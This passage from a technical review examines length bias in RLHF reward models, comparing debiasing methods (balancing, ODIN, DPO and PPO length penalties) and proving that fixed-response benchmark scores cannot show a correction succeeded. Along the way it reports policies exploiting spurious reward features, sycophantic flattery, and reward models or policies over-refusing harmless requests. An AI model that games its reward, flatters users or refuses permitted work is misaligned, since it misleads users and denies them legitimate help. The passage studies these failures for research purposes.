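| RLCD, balanced | 73.1 | 0.62 | 82 | 44 |
| RLCD, random pairing | 80.0 | 0.43 | 112 | 44 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but also most of the reward model's accuracy above chance. The model was 52.6% accurate, compared with 55.7% for always choosing the longer answer. The table has no policy results for balancing on WebGPT because the reward didn't rise during training.

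On Stack, the reward model's accuracy fell by about 8 points, but the policy improved. The annotators preferred its answers to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time, even though they were over 40% shorter. Some of the lost accuracy may not matter. The longer answer had more upvotes in 59.6% of pairs, so ignoring length makes votes harder to predict, whether or not the longer answers were better.

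On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation, even though length no longer predicted the preferred response in the training data. To find out why reward models learn length so readily, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score difference for each training pair. Most differences stayed near zero, but among pairs with a large difference, the reward model mostly gave the longer response the higher score, including when the shorter one was labelled as better. The reward model may therefore learn to favour length from a small set of easy examples, even when the dataset as a whole is balanced.

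Random pairing passed both tests of the reward model on all three datasets, because the correlation fell and accuracy stayed the same or rose. But on RLCD the resulting policy wrote longer answers than the ordinary one and won only 44% of comparisons. A third method, which trained only on pairs that the reward model found hard to separate, did worse than random pairing on both tests on RLCD, with 77.2% accuracy and a correlation of 0.57, yet its policy won 50% of comparisons. The reward model tests therefore ranked these two methods in the wrong order on that dataset.

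### Balancing and *ODIN* on WebGPT

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) repeated the balancing experiment on WebGPT. Lamparth and colleagues report that the reward model lost only 3.2 points of accuracy, compared with 8.9 in Singhal and colleagues' experiment, and that a policy could be trained on it. Bu and colleagues also re-implemented *ODIN*. Their own method adds back the length score that *ODIN* discards, and the reward model learns how much weight to give that score for each prompt.

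GPT-4o compared each policy with the one trained on an ordinary reward model. The policy wrote 198 tokens on average before this training.

| Reward used in training | Average length (tokens) | Wins (%) | Losses (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25 | 45 |
| *ODIN* | 206 | 28 | 31 |
| Length weighted by prompt | 228 | 37 | 28 |

The policy trained with balanced data wrote much shorter answers than it had at the start and clearly lost. It would have looked like a success on correlation or response length alone. It probably lost because its answers were missing content. On prompts where annotators had preferred the longer response, both balancing and *ODIN* more than doubled the reward model's failure rate.

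The debiased policies rank in order of answer length, so a GPT-4o preference for long answers could explain part of the differences between them. It can't explain why the last policy beat the ordinary one, because the last policy's answers were shorter. That result is a good reason to let the reward for length depend on the prompt, although it comes from a single training run with no stated margin of error.

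### Conflicting results for *ODIN*

*ODIN*'s original evaluation, described in the previous section, found that training with its reward model led to better answers than training with ordinary reward models when answers of the same length were compared. Bu and colleagues found no advantage, but they compared policies after the same number of training steps, when the *ODIN* policy's answers were about a fifth shorter than the ordinary policy's.

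*ODIN* won 28% and lost 31%, which is close to even. If GPT-4o favours longer answers, a near-even result with much shorter answers suggests *ODIN* would win at equal length. If GPT-4o is neutral about length, *ODIN* made the answers shorter without making them better or worse, which many users would welcome. The experiments also used different preference data, so the method may work better on one dataset than another.

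The original evaluation never directly compared an *ODIN* policy with one trained without a length penalty on an ordinary reward model.

A second re-implementation, by Kim and colleagues, looks worse for *ODIN*. They used the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. On AlpacaEval, the *ODIN* policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary policy and 17.0% for the starting model. Since the metric adjusts for length, shorter answers are less likely to explain *ODIN*'s low score here.

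But the *ODIN* policy was worse after training than before. Lamparth and colleagues therefore say that the re-implementation may have failed, for example because of poor training settings. Kim and colleagues were also comparing *ODIN* with their own method, which scored 37.2%, and researchers usually have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Their test would be more convincing if they had reproduced *ODIN*'s original result before moving to the new model.

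### Length penalties in DPO

Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO shortens answers, but its effect on quality varies across tests. If training reached its theoretical optimum, the penalty would be the same as subtracting a fixed amount per token from the implicit reward.

In one of Park and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries with those that people had preferred in the dataset. With β at 0.05, the policy won about 56% of the time without a penalty, and about 45% and 44% with the two penalty strengths. Park and colleagues call this drop statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each figure comes from one training run, so neither group could account for variation between runs. At other values of β, and on dialogue data, the changes were within the margin of error.

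Park and colleagues measure their main reported gains by comparing a penalised run at one β with an unpenalised run at another, so some of the gain may come from the change in β.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* includes a re-test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. As Lamparth and colleagues summarise it, answers got shorter, the length-controlled win rate stayed flat or fell, and scores fell on MT-Bench, where a judge model grades answers without adjusting for length. The judge's bias could partly explain the lower MT-Bench scores, but the length-controlled win rate should have risen if the shorter answers were better.

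Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They ran ordinary and length-penalised DPO on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models and measured win rates against a base model on Arena-Hard.

| Starting model and method | Win rate (%) | Average length (tokens) | Average over nine benchmarks (%) |
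| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 chat model, DPO | 44.1 | 701 | 64.86 |
| Llama 3.1 chat model, DPO with penalty | 46.6 | 691 | 65.04 |
| Llama 3 fine-tuned model, DPO | 38.6 | 437 | 53.28 |
| Llama 3 fine-tuned model, DPO with penalty | 41.0 | 407 | 53.29 |

The win rate rose by over 2 points in both cases, while the benchmark average barely changed. A judge could notice an improvement in clarity or tone, but the benchmarks mostly have fixed right answers and would not measure it. Some individual benchmark scores also changed more than the average. The second model's accuracy fell from 38.3% to 35.9% on a test of following instructions and rose from 59.2% to 60.4% on a programming test.

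### Length penalties in PPO

Li and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using a flat penalty of 0.001 per unit of length. They compared this with several other reward models, including a standard one from Skywork. For the Llama 3.1 chat model, the benchmarks disagree about whether the penalty helped:

| Benchmark | Skywork reward model (%) | Length penalty (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school maths | 84.6 | 76.0 |
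| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Programming | 68.3 | 60.4 |
| Trivia | 49.0 | 47.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 53.9 | 78.9 |
| Average of all nine | 63.3 | 61.4 |

The 25-point gain in reading comprehension is so large that it may reflect how the policy presents its answers rather than better comprehension. Without that test, the penalty would look much worse. For the other starting model, the averages were nearly equal, at 56.9% and 56.5%. The same penalty therefore clearly hurt one policy on most of these tests but did little damage to the other, so a result from one starting model is weak evidence about another.

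Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed penalty on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Lamparth and colleagues report that the GPT-4-judged win rate still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues attributed the remaining problem to over-cautious refusals, which a length penalty doesn't address. They showed examples but didn't check whether the unpenalised policy refused just as often, so we can't tell if the penalty made refusals more common.

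### A lower correlation with a less accurate reward model

Li and colleagues' own method makes it hard for a small classifier to tell, from the reward model's internal representations, which of two responses is longer. On RM-Bench, the pooled correlation between reward and length was only modestly lower for their reward model (0.468) than for an ordinary one (0.533). Yet the policy trained on their reward model averaged 66.2% on the nine benchmarks, ahead of all the alternatives, and wrote 679 tokens on Arena-Hard, compared with 754 for the baseline. Calibration reduced the pooled correlation far more in the best-of-64 test but brought much less benefit.

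They then tried removing length bias and agreement bias at once. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some responses in a preference dataset, mostly the preferred ones, so that a reward model would learn to favour agreement. They trained one reward model without debiasing, one debiased for length and one debiased for both.

| Share of data affected | Debiased for | Correlation with length | Hard accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
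| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | nothing | 0.481 | 39.88 | 67.25 |
| 40% | length | 0.424 | 44.25 | 68.44 |
| 40% | both | 0.445 | 46.85 | 69.96 |
| 80% | nothing | 0.467 | 37.58 | 65.76 |
| 80% | length | 0.408 | 44.78 | 68.53 |
| 80% | both | 0.424 | 45.15 | 68.85 |

In both settings, the model debiased for length alone had the lowest correlation, but the model debiased for both length and style was the most accurate. A developer who chose the model with the lowest correlation would therefore pick the less accurate of the two. The accuracy gap is 1.5 points in the first setting and only 0.3 points in the second, which could be chance.

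Correcting for length also weakened the correction for agreement. With 40% of the data affected, Li and colleagues added the phrase to rejected responses and checked whether the reward model still scored the preferred response higher. It did 82.6% of the time without debiasing, 88.6% when debiased for agreement alone and 84.4% when debiased for both. The model debiased for both, which was the best on RM-Bench, therefore kept less than a third of the improvement from debiasing for agreement alone.

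### A survey of 30 works

Lamparth and colleagues looked for evidence of success in 30 published works on removing biases from rewards, including biases unrelated to length. They required that, in the policy's responses after training or selection, true quality rose compared with the policy without debiasing and no spurious feature changed other than the targeted one. They derived these criteria from a theorem in the same paper about what one can infer from scores on fixed responses. They ignored changes within a work's reported margins of error. If a work reported none, they went by whether the figure rose or fell.

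| Evidence | Works |
| --- | --- |
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the work didn't track enough other features | 12 |
| Effect on the policy's quality unmeasured or not isolated | 13 |

The five works with evidence of failure are the balancing experiments by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues, Park and colleagues' penalty for DPO, calibration, and the activation correction. A bad result in one setting is enough to put a work in this group. Balancing is included despite its good result on Stack, and the activation correction is included because of the AllenAI model, although it improved the win rate for the other four. For calibration and the activation correction, the evidence of failure comes from the best-of-64 re-test, not the original papers. The survey lists its own authors' earlier method as a failure, which counts in its favour.

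The twelve works with improved quality include *ODIN*, Zhao and colleagues' bias fitting, and the methods by Shen and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. Some of their gains are large. For example, RRM, a 2025 method that adds training pairs built from mismatched prompts and responses, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5% with shorter answers. However, its reward model's accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

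Very few of the works measured other features of the policy's responses. CROME, a 2026 method that trains on responses edited by a language model, is an exception. Its developers found that the rate at which selected responses refused harmless requests was 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than with an ordinary reward model. None of the 30 works measured how confident the policy's answers sounded, although a length penalty can remove expressions of doubt, and reward models often score confident answers higher.

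Some of the thirteen undetermined works never tested a policy. For example, ArmoRM, a reward model that combines several scores, was tested only on RewardBench. Its developers removed each score's correlation with verbosity before combining the scores, but this doesn't guarantee that the final score is uncorrelated with verbosity. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) examined selected responses and found that penalizing flattery reduced it, but they didn't measure the quality of the responses.

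*Patterning in Practice* reweighted training data, which improved accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs but lowered accuracy on one set of easy safety pairs by 44 points. The researchers traced the drop to the pairs they had given less weight, in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. The reward model had apparently learned to prefer refusing harmless requests. Nobody trained a policy on this reward model, so we don't know how much harm that preference would do.

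The survey applies its authors' own framework, and the second criterion is strict. Researchers can't measure every spurious feature, so they can only rule out changes in the ones they checked. None of the 30 works met the standard, which is evidence of a gap in reporting but doesn't mean that all 30 methods failed. Several of the twelve probably improve policies in the settings their developers tested.

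Some placements are also debatable. Lamparth and colleagues put Li and colleagues' method among the thirteen because they think its results mix removing bias with improving generally on the benchmarks. But Li and colleagues trained policies on several reward models and compared the policies' win rates, lengths and accuracy, which is more than some of the twelve did.

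## Why a score on fixed responses cannot prove success

The survey's criteria rest on a theorem about fixed-response scores, which are measures computed on responses chosen in advance. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such score can always distinguish a correction that improves the policy from one that harms it. This applies to accuracy on preference pairs, reward–length correlation, RM-Bench's hard score and any combination of these, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test response.

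Subtracting a fitted length effect removes the reward's dependence on length over the responses used for the fit. If the fit is a straight line, the reward's dependence on other features of those responses doesn't change. But training moves the policy away from those responses and toward ones that score higher under the corrected reward, where the subtraction may be too large or too small.

If a reward still depends on length after correction, it can strongly change how long a policy's responses become. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the reward came from a critic, a model that scores answers, whose raw scores favoured short ones. The paper compared four strengths of length correction. With no correction, responses became 35% shorter during training. With the two partial corrections, they became 4% shorter and 13% longer, and with the full correction they became 34% longer. The correction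 had weakened the correlation between score and length among correct answers, from −0.58 to −0.26, but had reversed it among incorrect answers, from −0.32 to +0.22.

### Five possible outcomes

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies that start from the same reference policy and use the same β. One maximises the original reward and the other the corrected reward. Two differences between them matter:

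- The change in true reward is the average true quality of the corrected policy's responses minus the average for the uncorrected policy.
- Off-target drift is the same difference for a spurious feature that the correction did not target, such as confidence when the target was length.

| Change in true reward | No off-target drift | Off-target drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
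| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The table doesn't show the change in length. A correction that made answers a third shorter without making them better or worse would count as having no effect, even though many readers would prefer the shorter answers. The table would count that benefit only if the definition of true quality included brevity.

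### Four policies with the same test scores

The proof is a small example with made-up numbers. It describes each response by its length, its confidence and its quality, on scales where the reference policy's average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Only quality matters to the user, but the reward model adds up all three:

reward = length + confidence + quality

Length, confidence and quality vary independently in the test set, so a researcher who estimates the effect of length finds exactly 1 point per unit. Subtracting that effect leaves confidence + quality.

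Suppose developers use this reward model with four reference policies. In each, the features follow bell curves, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated with each other. The policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features.

As described earlier, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(reward/β). With bell curves, this raises the average of each feature by that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β. With β = 1, the original reward raises average quality by

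1 + correlation between length and quality

The 1 comes from the quality included directly in the reward. The second term comes from the reward also favouring length, which is correlated with quality. Removing length from the reward leaves only the 1, so the correction changes quality by minus the length–quality correlation. It also changes confidence by minus the length–confidence correlation.

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
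| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution (harmful) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the reference policy's longer responses tend to be its better ones. Rewarding length therefore happened to improve quality, and the correction removed that improvement.

Every fixed-response score is the same in all four cases because the test responses, their true quality and both versions of the reward are the same. The cases differ only in the reference policy, which doesn't affect these scores.

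To tell the four cases apart, researchers have to train or select with the original reward as well as the corrected one, because the cases differ in how the uncorrected policy would have turned out. Tracking length during training wouldn't help, since the correction lowers average length by exactly 1 in all four cases. Examining the corrected policy alone wouldn't be enough either, since its average confidence and quality are both 1 in every case.

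The word "substitution" fits the third row badly, since confidence falls there and the policy has not swapped one spurious feature for another. The classification uses the word for drift in either direction. The example would show an actual swap if longer responses from the reference policy were less confident, with a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0.5. The correction would then raise confidence by 0.5 and still lower quality by 0.3, and the test scores would be the same.

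The theorem is fairly intuitive, because a score can't reflect something it never takes as input. It shows only that the four outcomes are possible, not how often each occurs. But developers publish reward models for other people to use with their own policies, and they report a single set of benchmark scores. The theorem shows that whether a correction works can depend on the policy, so a claim of success needs to specify which policy it applies to.

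### Rescaling the reward

Ranking accuracy also does not measure the size of the difference between two rewards, even if the reference policy never changes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy using only the sign of that difference, so halving every reward has no effect on accuracy.

The scale of the rewards does affect training, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. In the earlier example, the padded response had a reward 0.2 higher than the plain one, and the optimal policy wrote it 7.4 times as often. If all the rewards were half as large, the policy would write it only 2.7 times as often.

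Corrections usually also change the reward's scale. In the example above, removing length lowers the reward's variance on the test set from 3 to 2. Multiplying the corrected reward by 1.22 would restore the original spread without changing any rankings, but it would raise average confidence and quality in the corrected policy from 1 to 1.22. In the first row, confidence would now rise by 0.22, which turns success into contaminated success. In the last row, quality would fall by 0.28 instead of 0.5 while confidence rose by 0.22, which turns overcorrection into substitution.

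A correction can also increase the variance of the rewards. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, length is negatively correlated with the other rewarded features, and removing it raises the variance from 1.25 to 2.

Researchers can fix this blind spot much more easily than the first by reporting the standard deviation of the rewards on a fixed set before and after the correction. Some training code divides rewards by their current spread at each step, which cancels a uniform rescaling. But the spread changes as the policy does, so it is worth logging during training too.

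### A length penalty in a real training run

Lamparth and colleagues used the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier to look for substitution in practice. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, using the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model and prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. For each penalty, they did four 600-step runs with different random seeds.

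They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, each policy also had to give the probability that its answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against the reference answers. To measure sycophancy, they challenged correct answers and counted how often the policy abandoned them. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

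| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 (59–62) | 61 (59–63) | 62 (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 (53–58) | 52 (47–57) | 41 (29–52) |
| Stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 (78–82) | 82 (80–83) | 84 (82–85) |
| Correct answers abandoned (%) | 65 | 58 (52–64) | 65 (59–70) | 60 (54–66) |

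Under the larger penalty, TriviaQA accuracy fell and the policy's confidence became less informative. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, where 50% would mean that confidence was useless. MMLU accuracy held steady, so a developer who tracked only MMLU accuracy and response length would probably have called the penalty a success.

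The runs without a penalty showed no such damage. They differed from the others only in the penalty and the random seeds, so the penalty is the likely cause.

The evidence that the policy swapped length for confidence is weaker. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 points of the 19-point increase came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model favoured confident answers from these policies. They also measured confidence as a stated probability on trivia questions, which isn't the same as a confident tone in the responses that training rewarded.

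Their explanation is still plausible. They cite evidence that models hedge at greater length when unsure, which fits the case described above in which longer responses are less confident. Reward models also often score confident answers higher. If confidence rose only by chance, the outcome would be overcorrection instead of substitution, but the penalty would have failed either way.

The larger penalty was also heavy enough that it could offset a large loss of quality, as measured by the reward model. Shortening a response by 34 tokens reduced the penalty by 2.7 points, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 2.7 points lower should lose 94% of the time. With the smaller penalty, accuracy fell by 4 points, but the intervals overlap, so the drop could be noise. The researchers think four seeds were too few to detect an effect of that size.

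The seeds also produced quite different results. Sampling error on 1,000 questions would give an interval of about 3 points either way around 41%, but the actual interval is more than 11 points either way, so most of the uncertainty must come from differences between runs. The experiment used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the researchers didn't measure whether the penalty made the policy refuse to answer more often. The experiment is good evidence that substitution or overcorrection can happen in an ordinary setup, but it doesn't show how common either is.

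### What to report instead

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that researchers can always identify the outcome if they have responses from both the corrected and the uncorrected policy, know the true quality of each response, and have a list of the spurious features. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since researchers can compute the averages and look up the right cell in the table.

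The theorem is useful mainly because it makes clear what a debiasing study should report. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- Use the original and corrected rewards with the same reference policy, in best-of-N or a short training run, and compare the quality of the results.
- Measure off-target features in both sets of responses, including at least confidence and sycophancy when the target is length.
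- Repeat the comparison with at least two reference policies of different origins.
- Report the spread of the rewards before and after the correction.

They recommend tracking sycophancy partly because of their analysis of 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Other users had judged the posters to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post. A reward for brevity might therefore favour flattery. This risk is worth checking, but the evidence for it is thin. When the researchers asked the same models for a simple verdict on who was at fault, the verdicts had no reliable association with length, and sycophancy didn't clearly change in the GRPO experiment.

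If quality falls, researchers should also try partial corrections, such as removing 25%, 50% and 75% of the estimated length effect. If one of these improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the reward for length was probably useful. In the last row of the worked example, removing a fraction c of the length effect changes quality by −0.5 × c, so even a small correction lowers quality.

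Whether the correction raises or lowers quality can also depend on the responses used to fit it, even when the reward model and reference policy stay the same. In another constructed example, Lamparth and colleagues used a reward model whose reward fell with length among short responses and rose with length among longer ones. When they fitted the correction on responses of average length, the estimated slope was +1 and the correction lowered the policy's quality by 0.10. When they fitted it on responses 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the slope was −1.4. Subtracting a negative slope adds a bonus for length, which raised quality by 0.14 in this example.

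The classification also applies to DPO methods such as Park and colleagues' penalty, because it needs only the two trained policies and their responses.

The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to length-controlled AlpacaEval or Arena's human votes, because both score what the policy itself writes. It does apply to RewardBench and RM-Bench, which score responses that someone else chose. But AlpacaEval and Arena estimate only the change in quality, not off-target drift, so they can't distinguish success from contaminated success, or overcorrection from harmful substitution. Researchers who run AlpacaEval already have their policies' responses, though, and could measure confidence and sycophancy in them with little extra work.

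### What the positive theorem takes as given

The positive theorem takes the true quality of each response as given. In practice, researchers choose a stand-in for quality, and that choice can decide the outcome. The GRPO experiment uses accuracy on TriviaQA, which makes the result harmful substitution. With accuracy on MMLU, which didn't change, the same runs would count as neutral substitution. A judge model that applies the same criteria as the reward model will also tend to share the reward model's mistakes, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend a judge that doesn't depend on those criteria.

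Someone also has to supply the list of spurious features. If confidence had not been on the list, the GRPO result would have counted as overcorrection. If quality had risen, the same omission would have made a contaminated success look clean. Since no list can be complete, Lamparth and colleagues say researchers should claim only that they found no substitution among the features they measured.

Longer lists of features also produce more false alarms. If a correction has no off-target effects and researchers test ten independent features at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to change is about 40%. The classification makes no adjustment for this because it is designed to flag too many changes rather than miss one. A study that uses it should report the size of each change so that readers can ignore the trivial ones.

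Averages can also hide a change. If debiasing makes half of a policy's answers more confident and the other half less confident by the same amount, the average stays the same and the classification shows no drift.

### When fixed responses are enough

The impossibility proof depends on the test responses differing from what the reference policy writes. If the reference policy wrote the test responses and researchers know β, fixed responses can be enough in principle, because researchers can weight each response by e^(reward/β) and calculate the optimal policy's averages.

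Suppose the reference policy gives two responses to a prompt equally often. The first has a reward of 0 and a true quality of 0.4, and the second has a reward of 1 and a true quality of 0.6. With β at 1, the optimal policy gives the second response 73% of the time, for an average quality of 0.55. If a correction lowers the second reward to 0, the policy gives each response half the time and average quality falls to 0.50, so the correction did harm. We can calculate this without training a policy, and we can use the same weights to calculate the off-target drift.

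This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the calculation uses information about the reference policy that an ordinary benchmark score doesn't include. The calculation also needs the true quality of each response and a list of spurious features.

The method becomes unreliable when β is small. When β is 0.1, a response whose reward is 1 point higher gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few responses can determine the whole estimate. The responses that matter most may be missing from the sample if the reference policy rarely produces them. The calculation also describes the theoretical optimum, which a real training run doesn't reach. The method is a first check that takes little compute, and it is most useful when developers plan to keep the policy close to its starting point.

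### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Fixed-response scores can be informative without proving success. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well accuracy on RewardBench predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, each on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairings.

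For each pairing, they optimised one policy against the imperfect reward model and another against the "true" one. They then divided the first policy's gain in true reward by the second's. A result of 1 means both policies gained equally, and a result below 0 means training against the imperfect reward model made the policy worse than before.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore predicted the result far better than guessing would, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. The PPO runs had no penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues report that the correlation was 0.67 when the penalty was moderate, which is closer to normal practice.

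The choice of test prompts made a large difference. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with results on maths prompts under best-of-N, but at only 0.15 under PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO, because training on all of them changes the same policy.

They also replaced RewardBench's responses with responses from the reference policy, the model they were about to optimise. These are closer to what the reward model will score in training, but the correlation rose only slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. So drawing test responses from the reference policy doesn't always make accuracy a better predictor. The reweighting method described above also uses such responses, but it takes into account the size of each reward and not just the order.

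These correlations probably overstate how well accuracy would work for judging a debiasing method. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model broadly worse, which accuracy detects well. A length correction makes a targeted change, often with little effect on accuracy, and the policy may then exploit a particular feature. Also, the true reward in these experiments came from another reward model of the same kind, not from human judgment.

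Lamparth and colleagues describe another study, in which researchers trained policies with four reward models built on Tülu 2. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average on later tests, and one that scored 73.6 produced the policy with the highest. The policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run, so the reversal may be due to chance. But many debiasing papers report improvements about that small. Developers can use accuracy to discard clearly bad reward models before spending money on training, but not to determine which of two similar ones will produce the better policy.
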